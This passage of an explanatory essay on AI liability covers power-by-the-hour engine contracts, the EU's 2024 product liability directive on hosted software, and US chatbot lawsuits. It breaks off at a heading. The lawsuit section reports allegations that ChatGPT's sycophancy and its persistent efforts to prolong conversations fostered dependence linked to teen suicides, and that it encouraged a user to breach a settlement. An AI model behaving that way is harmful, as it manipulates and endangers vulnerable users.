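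Engines under hourly contracts had a raw average of 3,369 hours between removals, compared with 3,712 under time and materials. The shorter interval may reflect which customers choose hourly contracts rather than the effect of the contracts themselves, since an airline that expects trouble with its engines has more reason to want repairs included.

The researchers dealt with this by estimating two equations together:

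*z* = 1 if *wγ* + *υ* > 0, and otherwise 0

*y* = *xβ* + *δz* + *ε*

The first equation predicts whether an engine has an hourly contract (*z* = 1) from *w*, the engine's model and the size of the customer's fleet. The second estimates how the hours between removals, *y*, depend on the contract, whose effect is *δ*, and on *x*, the engine's model and starting age. The terms *υ* and *ε* represent all the factors missing from the data, such as how roughly an airline treats its engines, and the method allows them to be correlated. The estimated correlation was −0.46, so customers who were unusually keen on hourly contracts also tended to have engines that were removed sooner, as the warranty comparison would suggest.

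| Method in the 2009 draft | Difference under hourly contracts, in flying hours between removals |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | −343 |
| Regression adjusting for engine model and age | −255 |
| Two-equation method | +790 |

An extra 790 hours is about 21% of the time-and-materials average. Other versions of the model gave increases of 391 to 887 hours, or roughly 11% to 24%, which is within the draft's range of 10–25%.

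The published *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* puts the improvement at 25–40%. This is the researchers' final estimate of the effect and replaces the draft's range from nearly three years earlier, so combining the two into "10–40%" would be a mistake. The draft's hours and margins of error don't apply to the published figure either. An estimate that changes this much between versions probably depends a good deal on modelling choices.

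The draft's main result is also less certain than it appears. After allowing for similarities among engines of the same airline, the 90% confidence interval runs from 32 to 1,548 hours, and a 95% interval would include zero. The method also assumes that fleet size is unrelated to customer characteristics missing from the data. That is questionable, because large airlines may fly different routes or maintain engines better between workshop visits. The draft also suggests that airlines with small fleets may work each aircraft harder. If engines in large fleets get gentler use or better care, the method could wrongly attribute some of the benefit to the contract.

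The comparison group is also a problem. Rolls-Royce told the researchers that independent workshops did most of the time-and-materials work, so the comparison group includes only customers who paid by the job and still came to the manufacturer. Rolls-Royce also helped to fund the research. It claims that TotalCare lengthens the interval between overhauls by around 25%, but that is not independent support, and its web page does not describe a comparison group.

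Reliability could have fallen instead. An airline that pays by the hour loses only flying time when an engine goes to the workshop, so it may send engines in more often. The manufacturer may also call them in for extra inspections. Both would shorten the time between removals even if the engines were in better condition. An airline that does not pay for wear may also treat its engines less gently, just as the experts in De Chiara and colleagues' model stop checking an AI's advice when the developer pays for mistakes.

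The published paper finds its results consistent with two explanations for why reliability rose anyway, which are more frequent scheduled maintenance and better work at each visit. More frequent maintenance could raise reliability, even though every removal counts against the engine, if short planned visits prevent enough breakdowns, since a major failure or check kept an engine in the workshop for about five weeks. Both explanations involve care after release. The draft had suggested that redesigning the engine might be the manufacturer's most important contribution, but the published abstract does not list redesign among the explanations. The evidence is therefore more informative about how hourly contracts affect upkeep than about whether they lead manufacturers to design better engines.

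### When every engine has the same fault

The Trent 1000, an engine used on the Boeing 787, had faults that better maintenance could not fix. Several parts wore out sooner than Rolls-Royce expected, and the company eventually identified nine components that needed a fix. An hourly contract works a bit like insurance, in that the manufacturer can cover a few bad engines with the fees from many good ones, but not when most of the engines share a flaw. Workshops and spare engines also ran short, and 42 aircraft were stuck on the ground in the second half of 2019.

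Rolls-Royce's *2018 Full Year Results* (2019) put the cash cost at £119 million in 2017 and £431 million in 2018. The cost rose to £578 million in 2019, when the company forecast a total of about £2.4 billion by the end of 2023. Its 2019 accounts included a charge of £1,361 million for the engine, after insurance. Rolls-Royce's *2020 Full Year Press Release* reports that the company then reversed £620 million of what it had set aside.

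The 2019 charge had two parts. Disruption to customers and extra workshop visits accounted for £703 million. The other £658 million came from a new estimate of how long one type of turbine blade would last, and consisted mainly of future losses on contracts that would no longer cover their costs. A manufacturer paid for time and materials can get more paid work when a blade wears out early, although warranties and angry customers would limit the gain. Because Rolls-Royce was paid by the flying hour, the new estimate cost it hundreds of millions of pounds before most of the extra repairs had taken place, which gave it a strong reason to fix the blade.

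Even so, the fix took years. In early 2020 Rolls-Royce expected regulators to certify an improved blade in the first half of 2021. But the company's *2023 Full Year Results* put certification in 2024, and Forecast International's *Rolls-Royce Profits Jump in 2025, Driven by Civil Aerospace and Cost Cuts* reports that it came in June 2025. The prospect of such losses also had not stopped the company from putting the flawed engine into service.

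Rolls-Royce also may not have borne the whole cost permanently. Insurers paid £173 million in 2019. The company has since renegotiated contracts with major airlines, and its *2025 Full Year Results* (2026) list better contract margins among the reasons its civil aerospace profit margin rose to 20.5%. The accounts do not show how much of this improvement offset the Trent 1000 costs, but it is consistent with Tsoy's point that a provider facing higher costs will try to recover them in its prices.

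Hourly contracts also make airlines dependent on the manufacturer's finances. At the end of 2019, Rolls-Royce's civil business had received a net £5.7 billion for work it had yet to do. Then the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and the company made an underlying operating loss of £2.0 billion in 2020. Hourly fees reward reliability, but the income from them also depends on demand for flights, which the manufacturer cannot control.

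### Mixed results in defence

The US Department of Defense adopted the same idea under the name "performance-based logistics" and required it for new weapons programmes from 2003. *Reliability or Inventory* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) cites early reports that the share of F/A-18 E/F fighters available for use rose from 67% to 85%, and the share of Aegis missile cruisers from 62% to 94%. These are before-and-after figures, so some or all of the gains may have come from other changes the Navy made.

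The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that programme offices "could not demonstrate" savings or better performance, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. In a 2008 report, which Guajardo and colleagues quote in their draft, the GAO described cost data as limited and the available results as mixed.

This is consistent with the engine study, because the GAO was also asking about value for money, and a contract can produce better engines and still be a bad deal for the customer. Guajardo and colleagues had no data on prices, and their draft leaves open whether the extra reliability was worth its cost to either side. Defence contracts are also harder to write. Rolls-Royce's hourly contracts use a single measure, flying hours, while many military ones combine several, including customer satisfaction. Suppliers were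 wary of a risk they did not know how to price. When the Pentagon asked 128 of them to bid for one such contract, five responded positively.

### Does it help if the supplier owns the equipment?

Kim and colleagues' model suggests another reason for disappointing results. A customer pays its supplier

*T* = *w* + *ps* − *vB*

where *w* is a fixed fee, *p* is the price paid for each of *s* spare units, and *v* is a penalty for each of *B* machines out of action for want of a spare. The traditional contract has no penalty (*v* = 0), and a pure performance contract pays nothing for spares (*p* = 0).

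A supplier can avoid the penalty by making the product more reliable or by stocking more spares. If the customer owns the spares and pays to hold them, the supplier will rely on them too much and invest too little in reliability. The performance contract still does better than the traditional one, but it gives the two sides the best combined result only when the supplier owns all the spares and so bears the full cost of both options. According to the paper, customers usually owned the spares, partly because armed forces did not like giving up control of them.

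Keeping ownership can also weaken a manufacturer's incentive to build things that last. A company that owns its old products can withdraw them so that they do not compete with its new ones, and if it plans to do so, it gains little from making them durable. General Motors could crush its leased electric cars because it had never sold them. A manufacturer cannot withdraw engines that an airline owns, because the airline can keep flying them or sell them to someone who will.

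When a product is new, only the manufacturer may know how reliable it is. *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* (2015) models this case and finds that suppliers overinvest in spares, so neither type of contract is efficient. The same problem could arise with AI models, which developers replace far more often than engine makers release new engines.

### What carries over to AI

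Some of the engine evidence applies quite directly to hosted AI. When a hosted model stops working, customers notice immediately and the provider may lose income. The provider also sees how the system behaves for many customers at once. Renaissance Innovator's *Power by the Hour and After Sales Market* (2011), written by one of the researchers on the engine study, gives the same reason for letting an engine's manufacturer carry the risk of breakdowns. A software provider also has an advantage over Rolls-Royce because it can often correct a fault without removing any equipment.

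But hosting a system does not make its fees performance-based. A provider that charges by the token earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, and if the customer has to ask again, the provider is paid again. In that respect the fee resembles a time-and-materials bill. Under a contract closer to the one for engines, the customer would pay only for work it accepts, such as a resolved complaint. The parties would then have to agree on what counts as resolved, which is much harder than counting flying hours.

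Even a well-designed fee rewards only what the customer cares about. An idle airliner can cost its owner hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, so airlines will pay a lot to keep their planes flying. People who live under the flight path hear the noise but are not parties to the contract, and the manufacturer earns more with every hour the engine flies. Similarly, an AI provider collects its fee even when a fraudster uses its model to write convincing letters to pensioners.

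Slow harm to users is also easy to miss, whereas an engine removal has a date, a cause and a cost. The service may never clearly fail someone who gradually comes to rely on its poor medical or financial advice, and that person may use it more as the problem gets worse. If fees rise with use, the provider then earns more from that person, and its records look the same as they would for a satisfied customer.

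Rare disasters are a different case. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2010) point out that keeping people and equipment ready for infrequent breakdowns is very expensive for a supplier, because both are idle most of the time. The engine study measured removals, which are routine, so it provides no evidence about crashes. Those engines also had compulsory maintenance checks whichever contract the airline chose, and Rolls-Royce needed certification to fit its improved blade. The hourly contracts added a financial incentive to safety rules that already applied, so their record is not evidence that such an incentive could replace those rules.

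## The EU directive that ties liability to continuing control

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive and puts part of Smith's argument into law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, and their liability lasts longer if they can still change a product after launch. The legal term for this ability is "manufacturer's control".

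The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December instead. The old directive covers only products launched before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered products launched on that day. The European Union corrected the date in May 2026.

A directive binds member states, which must turn it into national law. For this directive, those national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than its text, except where it allows them to differ. Some of its most important statements about software are in the recitals, the numbered reasons that come before the articles. Recitals create no rights by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

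### Hosted software is a product

Article 4 lists software among products but does not define "software". Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as a service, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A developer therefore cannot avoid strict product liability in the EU by hosting its model.

Under recital 17, the directive does not cover services as such. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer by doing so, although the adviser is still liable for mistakes in the letters under ordinary law. The directive does cover a digital service as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its use. Recital 17 gives the examples of traffic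 data in a navigation system and the service that regulates a smart fridge, but excludes internet access. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), adds the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service fails. The carmaker and the navigation company are both liable if the carmaker agreed to the connection.

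The directive seems to cover a company that keeps its model to itself and sells only answers or finished work, even though that company may never sell a product. A manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that never went on the market. The company might still argue that a model running on servers in Virginia is not in use "in the Union" when only its answers reach the EU, and courts may have to settle that.

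If another business builds an application on a hosted model, the model is a component of the application. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the application's design or from instructions the other company gave it.

### How control extends liability

Under Article 4(5), a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies updates or other components, modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing so. Being able to supply updates is also enough, even if the manufacturer never does. The English text does not join these two grounds with "and" or "or", but under recital 19 the ability to update is sufficient, and the German bill has "or". The definition covers almost any app or connected device whose maker can still send it a patch. It does not mention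 the ability to monitor a product or switch it off, so it is narrower than operational control. A manufacturer does not consent to other companies' add-ons just by making them technically possible.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the old directive, courts assessed this as of the moment the product went into circulation. Under Article 7(2)(e) of the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control after launch, the court considers the moment when that control ended. The directive lists this as one circumstance among several, while the German bill makes it a firm rule. Neither text expressly covers a product that is still under the manufacturer's control when it hurts somebody, as a hosted model will be. The sensible reading is that the court assesses the product as it was at the time of the harm.

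Article 11(1)(e) contains the state-of-knowledge defence, or development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot plead that its own engineers had not read the research. The relevant time is now the launch "or" the period of control. A manufacturer could argue that the "or" lets it rely on the defect having been undiscoverable at launch, but recital 52 refers only to the period of control, and the German bill uses the date on which control ended. On this stricter reading, the defence covers a controlled product only as long as the defect remains undiscoverable.

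Article 11 also lets a manufacturer escape by showing that a defect probably arose after launch. Article 11(2) takes this defence away if the product was within the manufacturer's control and the cause was one of the following:

- a related service, such as the navigation data;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

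Recital 51 nevertheless states that the directive creates no obligation to supply updates. Nobody can use the directive to force a company to patch its product, but a company that fails to supply a necessary patch is liable for the resulting injuries. This liability is close to the duty to update that American courts have mostly rejected.

A manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. A hosted provider can rarely use this argument, because its customers have nothing to install.

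Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better product or an update exists or comes out later. Without some protection for improvements, every patch could become evidence against the previous version. A court can still consider an update together with other evidence.

### The same fault in a hosted model and a sold copy

Suppose a company launches a home assistant on 1 March 2027. Some customers use a hosted version. Others buy a copy on launch day that runs on a box in their home and that the company cannot update. Both versions have the same flaw, which makes the assistant leave an electric heater on after a certain series of instructions. Nobody could have found it with the methods of 2027. In March 2029, researchers publish a new testing method that reveals the flaw. The company does nothing, and in June 2029 fires injure two customers, one with each version.

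| Question | Hosted model | Copy the company cannot update |
|---|---|---|
| When did the company's control end? | It had not ended | 1 March 2027 |
| As of when does the court judge the product's safety? | June 2029 | March 2027 |
| Could anyone have discovered the flaw by then? | Yes | No |
| Does the state-of-knowledge defence work? | No | Yes, where national law keeps it |
| Can the company argue that the defect arose later? | No | No, because the flaw was there at launch |
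| Likely result | The company pays | The company does not pay |

The results differ only because nobody could have discovered the flaw at launch. If good testing could have found it in 2027, the company would be liable for both fires. If both fires had happened in 2028, before the new method existed, the company could probably have used the defence for both.

Control also matters when the danger is new. Suppose that in 2029 hackers invent an attack that lets strangers operate the heater. The copy was safe by the standards of 2027, so the company can argue that any defect came later. It cannot make that argument about the hosted model, because it failed to supply a security update. Under Article 13, the hacker's part in the fire does not reduce the company's liability.

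In terms of the earlier model, the directive raises *s*, the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, in the cases where the developer can still act to prevent it. From March 2029 the company can prevent every further fire among its hosted customers with one change, and it will pay for the fires it fails to prevent. It also pays if a fire breaks out the day after the researchers publish, however quickly it reacts, whereas a negligence rule would probably excuse it.

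The directive gives the company no comparable incentive to help people who bought the copy, for instance by telling them to unplug it. It leaves that incentive to national fault rules, which still apply alongside it.

### Evidence and contract terms

An injured customer is unlikely to know why the heater stayed on. Article 9 lets a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for a hosted service could include logs and test results. The court can protect trade secrets, and recital 42 allows it to require the company to compile new documents from evidence it already has. National practice will vary. The survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order newly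 compiled documents, while Finland's would limit orders to existing evidence and rule out fines for refusing.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If a defect is established and typically causes that kind of harm, the court presumes that it caused the harm in this case.

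A more general rule applies to complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to Recital 48, a person suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

These rules weaken a provider's incentive to avoid recording how its system behaves. If a provider keeps logs and withholds them, a court presumes that the product is defective. A provider that never kept logs can't be penalized for withholding them, but under recital 46 a court also presumes a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires, and the rule for complex cases may help the claimant even without logs. The directive therefore makes a provider without logs more likely to have to pay, but nobody yet knows by how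 much. The effect may differ between countries, since Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".

Under Article 15, a developer can't use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Offering the model "as is" or capping liability in the terms of service has no effect on a claim under the directive. Companies in the supply chain can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost.

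National law can't limit liability, and recital 56 expressly rules out financial ceilings. Germany's old law capped a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries, and its new law drops that cap. A national law implementing the directive therefore couldn't adopt Trout's proposal for AI catastrophes, which combines a cap with compulsory insurance. The directive doesn't require insurance, so a judgment larger than the developer's assets would still go partly unpaid. Member states may but don't have to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

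### Can a manufacturer escape by stopping its updates?

A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it is able to supply updates, even if it stops supplying them. The provider of a hosted model can change the model at any time, so the provider keeps control until it shuts the service down. Freezing the model would be a poor strategy, since the provider would remain liable without using its best means of reducing that liability.

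A company that sells copies can also end its control by dismantling its update system, because control ends on the day the company can no longer change the copies. Hiring a contractor to supply the updates would not end it, because the directive also counts the ability to supply updates through a third party as control.

Even a company that really withdraws remains liable for faults that someone could have discovered by then, and for necessary updates it had already failed to supply. Recital 30 lists a product's expected lifespan among the factors that affect how safe people can expect it to be, so a court might find a device defective if its maker sold it to last ten years and stopped supporting it after two. A court could also presume a defect if the company stopped updates that safety law required. Reed Smith advises companies to document their support periods and their decisions to end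 support.

The directive still gives companies an incentive to give up control from the start. A company worried about faults that nobody can yet find is better off selling a copy it can never update, like the box in the example. Smith had warned of this effect. The directive does not treat the inability to update as a defect in itself, although a court could find such a product defective if the public would expect its maker to keep it secure. Customers may also refuse to buy software that nobody can repair.

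### Models launched before the date

The old directive continues to govern products launched before 9 December 2026. A person injured by an AI assistant that went live in October 2026 may therefore first have to argue that hosted software is a product, which was disputed under the old law. "Placing on the market" means first making a product available in the EU. This suggests that a single hosted system has one launch date for all customers, so someone who subscribes to the assistant in 2028 might still have to rely on the old rules.

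Ordinary updates do not change this, but a substantial modification does. Under recital 40, a product counts as newly launched when an update, or the AI system's own continued learning, modifies it substantially. Product safety law may set the threshold. If it does not, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
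2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

An update that lets a text-only assistant make payments and control household appliances would probably qualify. A patch that only makes the assistant refuse dangerous requests would not, because it lowers the risk. A developer that mentioned appliances in its original assessment could try to avoid the first condition by saying that it foresaw the change. Replacing the whole model with a much more capable one would be harder to describe as a routine update. Developers often make such replacements, so the old law will probably matter for hosted AI for only a few years.

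Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product's launch, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. This period runs even if the manufacturer still controls the product, and only a substantial modification restarts it.

### Harm that the directive does not cover

The directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company harmed by a hosted model's failure has to rely on its contract. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes the defective product itself and property used only for work, and it also excludes data used even partly for work. If a hosted assistant damages a laptop that its owner uses both at work and at home, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files that served both purposes.

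Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count. Lost wages after a physical injury do, because they result from damage on the list. In October 2026, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) uses this warning to illustrate the gap for purely financial losses. If a faulty agent empties a customer's account, the customer may have no claim under the directive against the company that sold the agent.

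Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, and this exclusion is the hardest to apply to AI. The Court of Justice of the EU had already reached a similar conclusion about print in the *Krone* case (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

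A developer whose chatbot gives the same advice will argue that the answer is also information. The injured user can reply that recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and that this software produced a dangerous sentence when it ran. Recital 32 also helps the user, because it holds manufacturers responsible when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The user's argument seems stronger, since the newspaper only printed what a columnist had written, whereas the developer built the system that composes the answers. But no court has decided the point under the new directive, and much of the harm chatbots can do comes from what they tell people.

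There is also an exemption for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

### Operators, and users who are careless

EU policymakers had considered basing liability on operation as well as manufacture. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator decides to use a system and benefits from it, like the owner of a self-driving car. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides the ongoing support it needs. For technologies that typically pose a risk of serious harm in public places, the group proposed strict liability for whichever operator had more control over the risk.

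A developer that hosts its own model closely fits the description of a backend operator. The directive instead treats it as a manufacturer that has kept control of its product. This matters to victims because an operator under strict liability is liable for the harm its operation causes, whereas a manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective. If a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian while performing as safely as anyone could expect, the pedestrian has no claim under the directive. The expert group's proposal for strict liability, however, concerned things like vehicles and drones, and would probably not have covered an ordinary chatbot.

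The Commission also tried to make negligence claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Petruta Pirvan, a consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that this left a gap. The new product rules do not cover a company that uses a sound AI system carelessly, such as a clinic that feeds it the wrong data. A patient harmed this way has to prove the clinic's negligence under national law, which varies by country. Pirvan wants the Commission to bring back a revised version of the proposal.

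Pirvan also argues that AI resembles a service because its results depend on the people who build and use it. Prifti, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, made a similar case while the directive was still a proposal. The law could judge mass-produced goods by the result because makers could repeat it many times, but it judges surgeons and lawyers by how carefully they work because their results vary with skill. This seems a weak reason to treat a hosted model as a service. The model's answers vary, but one company built the system that gives them and can test it thousands of times before release. The argument is much stronger for the clinic, whose staff exercise individual judgment.

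*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a renewed debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, is enough. But a safety regulation does not by itself compensate people who have already been harmed.

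### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

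These delays matter because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. Until a late country changes its law, claimants there have to rely on the old rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of those rules allows.

Countries that meet the deadline will still differ on the state-of-knowledge defence, which decided the case of the sold copy in the heater example. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law did before. A Finnish buyer of the copy could therefore win a case that a German buyer would lose, if the court found the assistant defective by the standards of 2027.

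Unlike the EU directive, the United Kingdom's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item. That Act deals with safety regulation. Compensation claims in Great Britain still fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers goods and electricity and does not mention software, so a person hurt by a purely hosted model would have great difficulty bringing a strict liability claim there. Northern Ireland is an exception. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that it has to implement the new directive by the same date as the member states, so a hosted assistant may soon count as a product there.

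## American chatbot suits and the question of product or service

The EU directive treats hosted software as a product. No American statute settles whether it is a product or a service, so judges are deciding the question in suits filed by chatbot users and their families. An injured person can rely on strict product liability if a chatbot is a product, but usually has to prove negligence if it is a service. A developer that hosts its model could get the more lenient rule because it sells a service, even though it can do more to prevent harm than a company that has shipped a copy.

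### What depends on the label

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, shows what plaintiffs gain if a chatbot is treated as a product. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This is one of California's two tests for a defective design, and under it the jury considers how the product behaved rather than how careful its maker was. Under the other test, from *Barker v. Lull* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

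In a negligence claim, the parents would have to show what a careful developer would have done and that OpenAI did not do it. The difference between negligence and product liability is smaller in states that follow the Restatement, because a plaintiff alleging a design defect there must identify a reasonable alternative design.

Whether a chatbot is classed as a product or a service also affects who else has to pay. Strict product liability extends to every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, so a shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website could owe damages for a fault it did not create. Under negligence, each company is liable only for its own carelessness.

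### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app where people chat with artificial characters. In October 2024, Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

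The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service and relying on the prevailing view that software is not a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). It also argued that the First Amendment protected what the characters said.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that conversations with the characters may have been the final cause of harm to Setzer, but reasoned that defects in the app's design had made those conversations possible. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the central passage, which treats the app as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A complaint that an app admits children without checking their age would be about design, while a complaint that a character expressed a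 bleak view of life would be about an idea.

Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The ruling has limited force because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they could support a lawsuit. In McLaughlin (2023), a tentative California ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, the judge held that merely alleging that the Uber app was a product was enough to proceed, and left the evidence for later. Conway refused in July 2025 to let Character Technologies take the question to an appeals court early. The parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

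Other courts had already disagreed about social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two decisions from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California state court dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". A federal court in California considered whether each challenged feature was a product and declined to classify whole platforms. Conway's approach is close to the federal court's. *Jacobs* also shows that the service label can defeat some negligence claims if the plaintiff frames them as claims about a product's design.

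### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest test is now in a California state court. In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases against OpenAI and the Raines' suit. Five of these eight cases concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. The plaintiffs in the other three survived what they describe as delusional disorders caused by ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in all eight cases blame the GPT-4o version. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted it on 3 February and covered twelve cases, because four more had arrived by then.

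The plaintiffs' petition identifies five features that it blames for psychological dependence:

- a memory that stored intimate details between conversations;
- human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy;
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels;
- persistent attempts to keep the conversation going;
- constant availability, which let the chatbot take the place of other people.

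The distinction in *Garcia* is easy to apply to memory, which an engineer can switch off without changing the opinions the chatbot expresses. Sycophancy is harder because it appears only in the chatbot's words, which a court might call ideas. A tendency that training produces and that shows up across thousands of conversations is probably better seen as part of the design. Challenging a tendency that a developer can measure and train the model to reduce is quite different from asking a court to rule on a single opinion.

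OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI's filings, as quoted by National Law Review, call ChatGPT "a software-based service". A ruling for OpenAI on this point would remove the strict liability claims and might weaken the negligent design claims, as in *Jacobs*, but it would not necessarily end the cases. The plaintiffs in all eight original cases also pleaded negligence, and some claim that OpenAI broke a criminal law against encouraging suicide. Another National Law Review commentary, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), therefore goes too far in predicting that the service framing "will be dispositive" if the court accepts it.

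In July 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits against OpenAI and said the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Microsoft is also a defendant. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question in them.

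### A chatbot as an unlicensed lawyer

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI on the opposite theory, that ChatGPT provides a professional service without a licence. The insurer stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre's disability benefits in 2021. She sued, and they settled in January 2024 with an agreement that released the insurer from all further claims over the policy. A year later, Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer explained that she could not. The complaint in Nippon Life (2026), filed in federal court in Chicago in March, alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her to try and helped her write the motion.

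The insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, for inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and for helping her to abuse the court process. None of these claims depends on product liability, which American courts generally do not use to compensate purely financial losses such as legal fees. The complaint therefore does not need to label ChatGPT consistently, and it describes ChatGPT as a "mass market service" and, two paragraphs later, as a product of OpenAI.

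OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted by the industry site Cloud Wars, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person "but a tool that relies on statistics" to predict words. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that she was responsible for the quality of her arguments.

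Calling ChatGPT a "tool" in Chicago and a "service" in San Francisco is not strictly contradictory, because a company can offer a tool as an online service. But services are usually exempt from strict liability to protect people who sell their judgment, and that reason hardly applies to ChatGPT if it exercises no judgment and only predicts words. The San Francisco plaintiffs could use the Chicago motion to argue this.

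We may learn little about this from the outcome in Chicago, because the insurer took an unusual legal approach. Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that a 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services. That seems the obvious law to use against a company, but the insurer relied on an older one about unlicensed persons. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

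The complaint also relies on OpenAI's operational control. It alleges that the company deploys every update centrally, monitors use through automated systems and logs, and employs people to review the model's output. The insurer needs allegations of this kind because it has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and meant to disrupt it, but general monitoring falls well short of showing that. Even if Dela Torre pasted the whole agreement into the chat, it is far from clear that a company "knows" everything its model has processed.

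### Geistfeld's test

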